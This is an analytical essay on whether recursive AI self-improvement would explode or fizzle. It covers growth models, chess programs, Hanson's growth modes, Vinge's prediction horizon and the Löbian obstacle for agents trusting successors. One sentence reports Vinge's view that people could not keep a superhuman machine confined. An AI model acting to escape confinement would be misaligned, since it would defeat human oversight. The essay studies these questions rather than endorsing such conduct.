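Chess programs are much easier to measure. Deep Blue had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion. The difference of about 500 points means odds of 18 to 1 in favour of the later program, on a fifth of the computing power. The usual argument that self-improvement will fizzle covers only the case where a fixed program gets more hardware, and in chess better ideas mattered far more. But human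 programmers had those ideas. The programs got no better at writing chess programs, so their improvement at chess did not help to design their successors.

### Reasons to expect shrinking gains

In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had seriously defended, at length, the view that self-improvement would fizzle out. Thorstad comes close to defending it, but he argues only that nobody has given good grounds for expecting growth to remain exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

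One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and a better angler can't bring them back. Likewise, putting AI systems to work on a problem won't stop it from getting harder.

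In Good's process, however, each improvement also makes the designer better at finding the next one. The outcome depends on whether the designer's skill rises faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and Thorstad notes that many arguments for explosive growth already allow for ideas getting harder to find. A better designer might also find improvements where nobody else could look. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, and his original paper describes "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a promising but distant kind of design and jumps straight to it instead of improving the current one step by step. He does not estimate how often that would work.

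Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a designer can speed up the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time, but not the rest, the program will never run more than ten times as fast. Mines, chip factories and power stations also take time to build. A fixed list of steps leaves out the possibility that a smarter designer could find a way to do without the slow one. But Yudkowsky accepts that the time needed to build new instruments could limit the pace of everything else, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile.

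Physical limits are more certain, but they may be a long way off. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest possible intelligence. Growth must end eventually, but it could end at twice or a million times the human level.

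Thorstad and Yudkowsky also disagree about who has to prove what. Thorstad says that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if progress suddenly became much harder just above the human level. They could both be right. There is no known barrier at the human level, which is a reason to expect machines to get some way past that level. But getting many orders of magnitude past it requires returns to hold up for dozens of generations, and none of the evidence extends that far.

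The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), an essay by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, questions whether the process would start. Hall estimates that about 30,000 people were working on AI and related fields, and assumes that together they were improving it at the pace of Moore's law, which means each person contributed an improvement of about 0.002 per cent a year. At that rate, a single human-level AI working only on itself would take about 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall argues that it would improve much faster by working as an accountant and buying better hardware and software with its salary.

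Hall's argument is a good one against the idea that a lone human-level program could transform itself overnight, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It is less relevant to Good's machine, because Hall gives the AI the productivity of one human researcher. He complains that stories of a sudden takeoff are circular because they seem to assume superhuman ability from the start. Good openly assumed that ability when he defined an ultraintelligent machine.

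Hall also imagines all 30,000 researchers being replaced by copies of an AI. The copies' output grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year and after a decade equals that of 5 billion people, which he calls an upper bound. But if 30,000 researchers can improve AI at the pace of Moore's law, 5 billion should be able to improve it much faster, unless the work has become correspondingly harder. Hall's upper bound assumes that it has, and he doesn't defend that assumption.

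### The missing function

The mathematics needed to put all this in a model is not difficult. Let f(I) be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence I can build, and apply f again and again. The machines keep improving as long as f(I) is greater than I. For example, suppose that people have an intelligence of 1 and that

f(I) = 1.1 × I^q

People then build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. This first gain does not depend on q, the strength of the link between a designer's intelligence and that of its designs, but later gains do. The proportionality thesis corresponds to q = 1. With q = 0.5, each percentage gain is about half the one before.

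| q | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.86 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| 0.98 | 1.1 | 2.39 | 21 | 117 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.59 | 117 | none |
| 1.02 | 1.1 | 2.84 | 3,170 | none |

With q = 0.98 the proportionality thesis is false, but the machines still end up more than 100 times as intelligent as people. The intelligence levels for q = 0.98 and q = 1.02 differ by less than 20 per cent after ten generations, but by a factor of about 150 after fifty.

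Formal models of Good's idea were missing because a modeller would have had to choose q, and that choice would have determined the result. Economists can use decades of data on research spending and output to estimate how fast human research runs into diminishing returns, but estimating q would require data from smarter-than-human designers working on their successors. The mathematics was not the obstacle, since Solomonoff had solved harder equations than these by 1985.

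Yudkowsky proposed that researchers write down a wide range of possible curves instead of choosing one, discard those that conflict with the history of brains, chips and chess programs, and see what the remaining ones have in common. He hoped for a handful of yes-or-no answers at most, and thought the full project would take at least a PhD thesis. The historical cases he collected show returns of almost every shape, and he concluded that no single law covers them all. These cases probably can't rule out either 0.98 or 1.02.

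## Extrapolating from a past with only human minds

We can't tell from history how much a designer's intelligence matters, because all past designers had much the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky observes that every known technology was invented by people whose brains had a volume of about 1,250 cubic centimetres and the same basic layout. The number of researchers grew and their tools improved, but none of them got a better-designed brain for the next round of research.

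A simple equation shows why this is a problem for anyone who fits a model to historical data. Suppose that technology grows at the percentage rate

g = c × N × b^θ

where N is the number of researchers, b is their average ability (with people today at 1) and c is a constant. The exponent θ measures how much ability matters. Throughout the data b is about 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so every value of θ fits the past equally well. Suppose machines with b = 2 then take over the research. Growth stays the same if θ is 0, doubles if θ is 1, and rises eightfold if θ is 3.

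More historical data would not help estimate the effect of ability, though it does help with population (N), which has varied a great deal. A contributor to *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an online discussion of long-run growth, notes that Kremer tested the effect of population by comparing societies that had been cut off from one another, where those that started with more people should have had faster technological progress. Nobody can run the same test for ability, because no isolated society had a different kind of brain.

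Living researchers differ in ability only within the human range. Human ancestors differed more, and the longest economic series go back far enough to include them. But the series Hanson uses has 54 data points since two million BC, and only two are earlier than 10,000 BC.

### Hanson's growth modes

When people don't know what causes an outcome, they can predict it from how similar cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the "outside view" in 1993. In Yudkowsky's example, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they estimate how long it will take. Picturing where and how they will do the shopping makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate.

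Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) applies this approach to the whole history of the world economy. The figures below come from a May 2000 revision. Economic historians have to infer early output from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence, so for most of the period the series is close to a population estimate.

Hanson fitted three exponential curves, one for each "mode" of growth, and combined them two at a time with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). With a = 1 this is a plain sum. The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode. The best fit for the arrival of farming was 2.4, a sharp switch, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, a very gradual change, perhaps because industry and farming improved each other.

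| Mode | Doubling time | Date it begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, world output will double every 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year.

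The narrow range is misleading. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his June 1998 announcement of the work, Hanson gave the next doubling time as between one month and four years. In the 2000 revision, he also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which gave anything from under three weeks to four years. In a 2008 blog post, he gave a range of a week to a month. In the abstract of the final version, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

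The date is even less certain. If industry multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did before being replaced, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also tested the model using only data up to 1900. It put industry's takeover at 2060 instead of 2020, and predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the actual rise was 37-fold. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost unchanged.

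More recent data fit the model less well. With a takeover in 2020, its equation implies that output should have been doubling about every 13 years in the two decades before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

This method doesn't depend on who does the research, so it would give the same forecast for a billion copied clerks as for one superhuman engineer. Hanson mentions computers that replace human labour as one possible cause of the next mode, and advanced nanotechnology as a source of still faster growth. Yet half the past jumps on his 2008 list (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) involved a new kind of mind. Listing them together assumes that a jump caused by better minds is about as large as one caused by better crops, and four cases are too few to check that.

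### The Lucas critique and Moore's law

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to distrust measured regularities. His example was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Governments seemed able to create more jobs by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern came from years when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation and people expected it to continue. When it let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices and adjusted to them. The curve shifted, and the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

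Lucas concluded that economists who want to predict the effect of a new policy should model the causes of the pattern, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to growth. A trend produced by human engineers may not hold if the engineers change, just as the Phillips curve did not hold when policy changed.

When Yudkowsky first met Kurzweil, he asked whether it made sense to extend Moore's law smoothly past the point where there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that such minds were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds got better at improving them, which would keep Moore's law on the same schedule. Yudkowsky warns against holding Kurzweil to an improvised reply, and says Kurzweil may have changed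 his position since.

Thorstad's figure of an 18-fold rise in research effort on chips between 1971 and 2014 allows a rough test of that reply. Transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose that programs do the research, and that they run twice as fast each time chips double in power. Each doubling then takes 1.14 ÷ 2, or 57 per cent, as long as the one before. For doublings to keep their old pace, the research each one needs would have to start rising by 100 per cent instead of 14 just when programs took over the work. Yudkowsky thinks such a coincidence would be a "miraculous irregularity".

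This leaves out the machines that were already involved. A reader of *The Weak Inside View*, a 2008 blog post in which Yudkowsky made a similar argument, objected that engineers increasingly rely on computers to design and check the next generation of chips. Keeping up the historical pace may therefore have required more and more help from machines, and the difficulty of improving chips may have grown much faster than the number of engineers suggests.

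Yudkowsky himself notes another complication, that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the pace the industry expected. Moore's law would then have been partly a target, like the Federal Reserve's target for inflation. A company with much faster engineers could have chosen to go faster or to employ fewer of them.

The argument also addresses only speed. Nobody knows how much more research an abler program would do. The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect the trend to break, but it doesn't provide a value for θ.

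### Which past to extrapolate

Yudkowsky objects to the outside view mainly because everyone who uses it picks a different reference class, the set of past cases to compare with. Kurzweil picked Moore's law and Hanson picked economic revolutions. One online commenter picked beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

Even people who study economic growth get very different curves. Roodman fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC and found that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, with a growth exponent of about 1.55. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, from a group that researches the future of AI, puts the exponent between 1.5 and 1.75. On the other hand, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, find that productivity rises by roughly fixed amounts and not by fixed percentages, which corresponds to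 an exponent of 0. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of earlier sections.)

| Past cases | Pattern | Forecast if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| World output as separate modes (Hanson) | Each mode over 100 times faster than the last | Output doubles in weeks |
| World output as one curve (Roodman) | Growth rate rises with output | Infinite output, with a median date of 2047 |
| Computing power per dollar (Kurzweil) | Smooth, accelerating growth | No break when machines pass human level |
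| Productivity in many countries (Jones and colleagues) | Fixed increments | Percentage growth slowly falls |
| Beliefs in a coming new world (online commenter) | None came true | Nothing unusual happens |

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they measure different things. Roodman points out that total output can accelerate even while productivity becomes harder to improve, because richer societies also add people and capital. But someone who wants to know what happens after smarter machines arrive still has to choose a row, and the data don't determine which one. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's. It should do worse on a new case that differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, and he takes the disagreement about reference classes as a sign that smarter machines differ too much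 from past cases for the outside view to work well.

The objection has less force against more modest uses of history that don't require choosing a curve. For example, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argues in a report on explosive growth that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out faster growth in the future, given how much growth has risen over the longer run.

Yudkowsky's approach is also weak because nobody can observe "difficulty". The figure of 14 per cent above comes from dividing research effort by progress, so any mistake about effort becomes a mistake about difficulty. If computers made each chip engineer ten times as productive between 1971 and 2014, real effort rose 180-fold, and each doubling took 27 per cent more work than the last, rather than 14. A theorist who can choose the difficulty curve freely can produce almost any forecast. Yudkowsky concedes that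 complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that curves nobody can observe directly leave plenty of room for error.

The prediction that faster researchers would speed up chip design is fairly safe, as long as thinking is the bottleneck, because it holds across all plausible values of a quantity that can't be observed. At 27 per cent, each doubling by machine researchers would still take only 64 per cent as long as the last. For difficulty to have risen fast enough to keep Kurzweil's schedule, computers would need to have made each engineer about 160,000 times as productive, which is very hard to believe. No comparable calculation is possible for smarter researchers, because θ could be almost anything.

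Hanson thinks people exaggerate the contrast between inside and outside views. In a reply to *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, he wrote that the two lie on a continuum and that the real question is "how well grounded are those abstractions". Yudkowsky would add that a well-grounded model can still be wrong in a predictable direction. He thinks Hanson's estimates are too low because they leave out bigger, faster and better-designed minds, all of which should raise growth.

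### Yudkowsky's three steps

Yudkowsky proposes testing a wide range of curves against history in three steps. The first is to turn each existing position separately into growth curves, equations that relate investment to results. Each position's supporters also have to say which historical facts would rule a curve out. For example, someone who believes that each small gain in intelligence takes an exponentially larger brain would have to explain how people got so far ahead of chimpanzees with brains only four times as large.

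The second step puts all the positions into one framework, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but doesn't try to decide who is right. The third step does try to decide, by giving simple and regular curves more weight at first and then adjusting the weights according to how well each curve predicted what happened. The researcher can then sample from the reweighted curves and change parts of the model to see which conclusions still hold.

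The first two steps would be useful whatever the third produced, since they would show exactly where Hanson, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree. The third step runs into the problem with θ. Suppose a researcher starts by weighting the values 0, 1 and 3 equally. All three predict human history equally well, so no amount of it changes these weights. Only evidence about minds of different ability, or an assumption that links θ to something observable, can change them. This is why Yudkowsky relied so heavily on human evolution, during which minds did change, although the evidence about it is poor.

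Roodman's study shows what can happen when the set of curves is too narrow. It fits a growth equation to the history of the world economy, which is something like what Yudkowsky wanted for intelligence. The equation includes random shocks, so growth might or might not explode to infinity. Under the fitted model, the chance that it never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. No historical record could justify such confidence about the real economy. The number is so small because every curve in the set belongs to one family. Yudkowsky had asked for a set wide enough to contain something close to the truth, which is much harder to write down. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

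The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, presented the project in April 2013 as an open problem in its research programme. It set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers and was willing to fund work from which it had a good chance of learning something new. Yudkowsky expected the output of early models to be mostly "Dunno".

The most direct result was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013). MIRI said it had collected the data to shed light on the questions in Yudkowsky's paper. Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI, reasoned that once the smartest minds are software, they may improve about as fast as people can improve algorithms. She therefore looked at how quickly algorithms had improved in satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning.

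In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Satisfiability programs got 5 to 15 per cent better each year in competitions. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half of that from hardware. Some optimization programs doubled in speed every year. Progress usually came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably take between six months and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

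This is useful evidence against the idea that software improves mainly through rare, enormous leaps, though Grace noticed some of the fields because their progress had been fast. It is much weaker evidence about returns on reinvestment. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces, but it is hard to find out how long people worked on a program or how much they borrowed from others, so most of the data show results without the effort behind them. Grace also warned that past rates may be a poor guide, since superhuman researchers would probably be more productive and attract more investment.

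*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) enlarged the survey, drawing on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. It lists Grace's study among earlier work on particular algorithms, and gives a much better picture of how fast human researchers improve algorithms. Nobody seems to have since developed the common framework or weighted the curves against history. Estimating θ would take a different kind of record, showing how much effort researchers of clearly different ability spent on the same problems.

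## Modelling an agent smarter than the modeller

Some people doubt that any record of past researchers would be enough to model a much smarter agent. A growth model has to specify what its agents achieve, and they argue that only someone just as smart as such an agent could work out what it would do. They conclude that nobody can put such an agent in a growth model.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge first met this problem in his fiction. He planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails whenever an author imagines a greater-than-human mind. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, quotes his account.

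Vinge (1993) applied this to forecasting in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be a point "where our models must be discarded", and that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Sandberg calls this the "prediction horizon" and lists it separately from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, because a single superhuman machine could make the future unpredictable without ever building another, and a series of ever smarter machines might still be predictable in the ways that matter for growth.

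Vinge still made some predictions about what lay beyond the wall. He expected progress to become much faster, and he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. In *Singularity*, a post to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and he found little to object to in Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". The difference matters because a modeller can work with agents that are hard to understand, but not with agents about which nobody can know anything.

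Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind running faster. It is easy to model because anyone who knows what an engineer can design in a year knows roughly what the same engineer could design in nine hours at a thousand times the speed. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. He observed that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and the early equations for machines that design machines also describe that kind. The argument from unpredictability applies mainly to the strong kind.

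### Predicting the result without the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance. A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, asks why the programmers couldn't have done the program's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but it would have taken far too long to be of any use during a game.

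Deep Blue's programmers knew it would steer towards positions it rated as good for itself, because they had built it to do so. They could be more confident about the outcome of a game than about the moves that would lead to it.

An imaginary program called RandomBlue, described on LessWrong, makes the point more exact. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. An observer with no idea which of the 20 possible first moves Deep Blue will make can give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If a quarter of the legal moves in each position are sound, RandomBlue has about one chance in 10²⁴ of making 40 sound moves in a row. The observer would also assume that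 a strange move is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

Deep Blue was not certain to beat Kasparov, though people sometimes tell the story that way. Kasparov won their first match, in 1996, by 4 to 2, according to a comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue*, and Deep Blue won the rematch by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Before the rematch, anyone predicting the result could at most have given odds, which doesn't require knowing the moves either. A player whose rating gives odds of 10 to 1 in each game should score about 5.5 points out of 6.

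A growth model needs only totals of this kind. The modeller has to know how able the next machine will be and how long it will take to build, but not its design. Demographers likewise forecast populations without knowing who will marry whom. Sandberg uses this comparison to answer a different complaint, that growth models treat technology as if it followed a fixed course, but it applies equally here. He says that nobody criticises population models for ignoring individual lives, and that leaving out such detail is a normal part of modelling.

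Details can also be unpredictable without superhuman minds. The only model of a prediction horizon in Sandberg's survey, by Kay Hamacher, describes a market of ordinary buyers and sellers in which price and quantity keep adjusting to supply and demand. With some supply and demand curves the market is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If an error of 1 per cent doubles at each step, it is larger than the price after seven steps. An economist who can't forecast the price at step seven may still have a good idea of the average over a hundred steps.

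A smarter agent's results are easier to forecast in chess than in research. Chess has fixed rules and clear outcomes, and programmers can run as many test games as they like. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Researchers, by contrast, can change the question, build a new instrument, or find that they never needed to solve the problem. There is also no record of superhuman researchers' results from which to calculate a rating. Deep Blue shows that a result can be predictable when the moves are not, but showing the same for research would take separate evidence.

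A modeller would need the same missing evidence to find out how much ability matters, so this isn't a new obstacle. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell which of several possible models is right, but modellers can still write them.

### Bounds on a smarter mind

Sandberg thought that a modeller who could not understand superhuman minds might still find limits on their abilities, and some limits apply to every mind. According to a result in physics, an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre can store at most about 10⁴³ bits. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time. Anything that needs matter or energy must therefore eventually grow more slowly than exponentially.

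Prediction also has limits. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyses a ball bouncing between three round disks and estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at every bounce. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond twelve bounces, however intelligent they are.

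These limits are solid, but they leave a lot of room. A one-terabyte disk holds about 8 × 10¹² bits, so storage could double about 100 times before reaching 10⁴³ bits. The pinball limit is tighter, but a good player can watch the ball and use the flippers, or tilt the table, without needing to predict twelve bounces.

Yudkowsky's objection to bounding a smarter agent's abilities is roughly that the agent will look for options the modeller has missed and choose the good ones. Suppose a modeller knows one method that improves a design by 10 per cent, and there are 100 methods the modeller has never heard of. If 99 of those make the design worse and one doubles its performance, a random choice among them would probably do harm, but an agent that can tell them apart will double the performance. Yudkowsky's own example of an option such an agent would ignore is a financial contract that costs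 a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. He concludes that trying to bound a smarter agent's abilities is "unreliable in a fundamental sense".

He concedes that new discoveries can bring bad news. Nineteenth-century scientists, for example, did not know that nothing can travel faster than light. This weakens the argument a little, because a smart agent can avoid a bad option but can't use a good one that turns out to be impossible. A forecast that relies on such an option will be too high.

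Yudkowsky was also uneasy about the argument because it seems impossible to defeat. Whatever limit somebody proposes, the agent might have found a way round it. We can't learn anything about the actual world from an argument that would work in any possible world. He admitted he did not know how people in a world with no hidden opportunities could discover this. He expected critics to dismiss the whole idea of an intelligence explosion for this reason, and stressed that his case was not meant to depend on this argument.

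Evidence can rule out some hidden opportunities. If any superintelligence could ever find a way to travel back to the present, there should be time travellers here now. The absence of visible aliens also makes faster-than-light travel less likely. But such evidence works only for opportunities that somebody else would already have used visibly. It doesn't help us judge whether there is a much better way to design computers.

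A smarter agent with the same resources as people can use any method they know, so if it wants the same result, it should do at least as well as they would. A growth model can therefore include a minimum research output for the agent without a theory of how it thinks. A maximum is much harder to justify, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't provide a number for it.

Yudkowsky sets bounds on a different quantity, the ability a machine needs to start an intelligence explosion. The lower bound comes from natural selection, which produced human minds without foresight, though by one estimate it went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. A designer with enough trials can therefore be much less intelligent than what it designs. For the upper bound, he imagines an AI with von Neumann's ability that explores computer science faster, and along more lines at once, than people ever have. If this AI can't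 build something better than itself, people can't either.

He guessed that the process would start at an intermediate level of machine ability, well short of surpassing people at everything. If so, the designers in the first few rounds would be no smarter than the best human engineers, and modellers would need a theory of much smarter minds only for later rounds.

### Trusting an unpredictable successor

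Computer scientists have built exact mathematical models of agents that design their own successors. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings, and it searches for proofs. It replaces its code only when it finds a proof that switching now will serve its goal better than continuing to search. Nobody has to predict what the new code will do. But the design does not guarantee how soon the machine will find such a proof, or how large the improvement will be.

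In related work, researchers mostly at MIRI have studied how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. On LessWrong, *tiling agents* are agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that such agents run into a problem if they rely on proof.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some system of axioms and rules called T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a smarter successor that would also need a proof of safety in T before acting. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one at a time, because it can't predict them. According to Arbital, it can reason about them only in general terms, such as through statements about every action the successor takes.

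1. Whatever the successor does, it will first have proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent cannot prove step 2 in T, even though it relies on T for all its own decisions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. If T proved that conditional for every statement S, it would also prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

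The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S is true". Suppose that T proves L. Checking a proof is routine, so T also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it proves S. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves that if it proves L, it proves S. Now suppose T also proves that if it proves S, then S is true. Then T proves that if it proves L, S is true. This is what L states, so T proves L, and therefore S.

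An agent can avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its successor. If it adds an axiom stating that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can then approve only a machine with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms, each stating that the system below is reliable, can have a line of 100 successors, each relying on weaker mathematics than the one before. Weakening the mathematics at each step would be an odd way to build increasingly able machines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

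Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the wider subject in *Vingean Reflection*, a paper MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). Vingean reflection is reasoning reliably about future versions of oneself that may be far more intelligent. They argued that such reasoning has to be abstract, and that the usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the best expected outcome, does not account for this. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

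Later work has tried to avoid this obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected outcomes keep their properties from one version to the next. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, instead proposes requiring self-modifying programs to attach a proof to each change, and thinks progress in language models and software verification makes this approach worth revisiting.

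All this research is about whether a successor will keep to certain standards. A proof that the successor's every action is safe would be equally valid whether the successor was 1 per cent or a thousand times more able than its designer, so it doesn't show how ability grows, which a growth model has to specify. Trust could still affect the timing. Yudkowsky expected that a careful project, which made its AI prove each change correct, would have to wait much longer before letting it improve itself. A modeller could include this as a longer generation time.

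The research undermines the claim that nobody can reason about a smarter agent. Hutter's extreme example is AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the measure of universal intelligence that he developed with Legg. No computer could run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it because its definition is exact. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably listen to a teacher, and that limited versions of it would probably improve themselves to earn more reward. Most of his questions about such agents were still open in 2012. AIXI is at best the endpoint of a series of improving machines, and its definition doesn't show how quickly they would reach it.

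### What people outside could measure

Testing a growth model with smarter-than-human agents would require observing them, and Hutter doubts that ordinary people could observe much. He imagines a society of simulated minds that design better and better computers to run on. At first, people outside the simulation could record events and replay them slowly, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow and they would have only coarse statistics, and Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

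He supports this by arguing that efficient minds would compress the data they store, and that perfectly compressed data look like random noise. A string of a million ones, for example, can be replaced by a short instruction to print a million ones. Perfect compression removes every regularity of this kind, so an outsider would find no pattern in the data.

The minds inside might not notice an explosion either. If they and their surroundings speed up equally, life feels the same to them and only the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds, none of them becomes more intelligent. Hutter therefore asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody inside or outside perceives it.

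This is less of a problem for growth models than for anyone hoping to understand the minds, because growth models use coarse statistics. In Hutter's story, human factories build computers from blueprints provided by the simulated minds. People could record the speed and date of each new computer without understanding its design.

Observers would find it harder to tell whether a better blueprint came from smarter designers or from the same designers thinking faster. Replaying a recording in slow motion might help while that was still possible. Hutter notes that people could follow events this way if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level. If the recording made no sense at any speed, the minds might be smarter, or they might just be good at compressing their data.

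## Recent models in which AI research becomes cheaper

In most recent models of AI research, economists assume that AI systems can already do research as well as people can, and that better software lets the same computers run more of them. The quantity that grows is efficiency, the amount of AI work of a given quality that one unit of computing power yields. This lets economists avoid the question of how intelligent a machine is, so they need no scale of intelligence or theory of superhuman minds. They can also use evidence about human researchers, because the AI researchers in the model are exactly as good as people.

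### Jones's equation with AI researchers

The starting point is an idea production function that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ is at most 1 because two teams may make the same discovery and large groups are hard to coordinate. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make progress 178 times as fast.

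The other exponent, β, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above zero. Once technology is four times as good, a research staff of fixed size produces half its original percentage growth if β is 0.5, and a quarter if β is 1. Steady percentage growth therefore requires ever more researchers, and a fixed number of people could never produce an explosion.

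Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let C be the computing power available to run them and let A be the efficiency of the software. Then

L = C × A

because doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers that can work at once. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of computing power stays the same, δ C^λ is a constant, and this is the simple growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p itself.)

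With λ = 0.75, the outcome depends on β as follows.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
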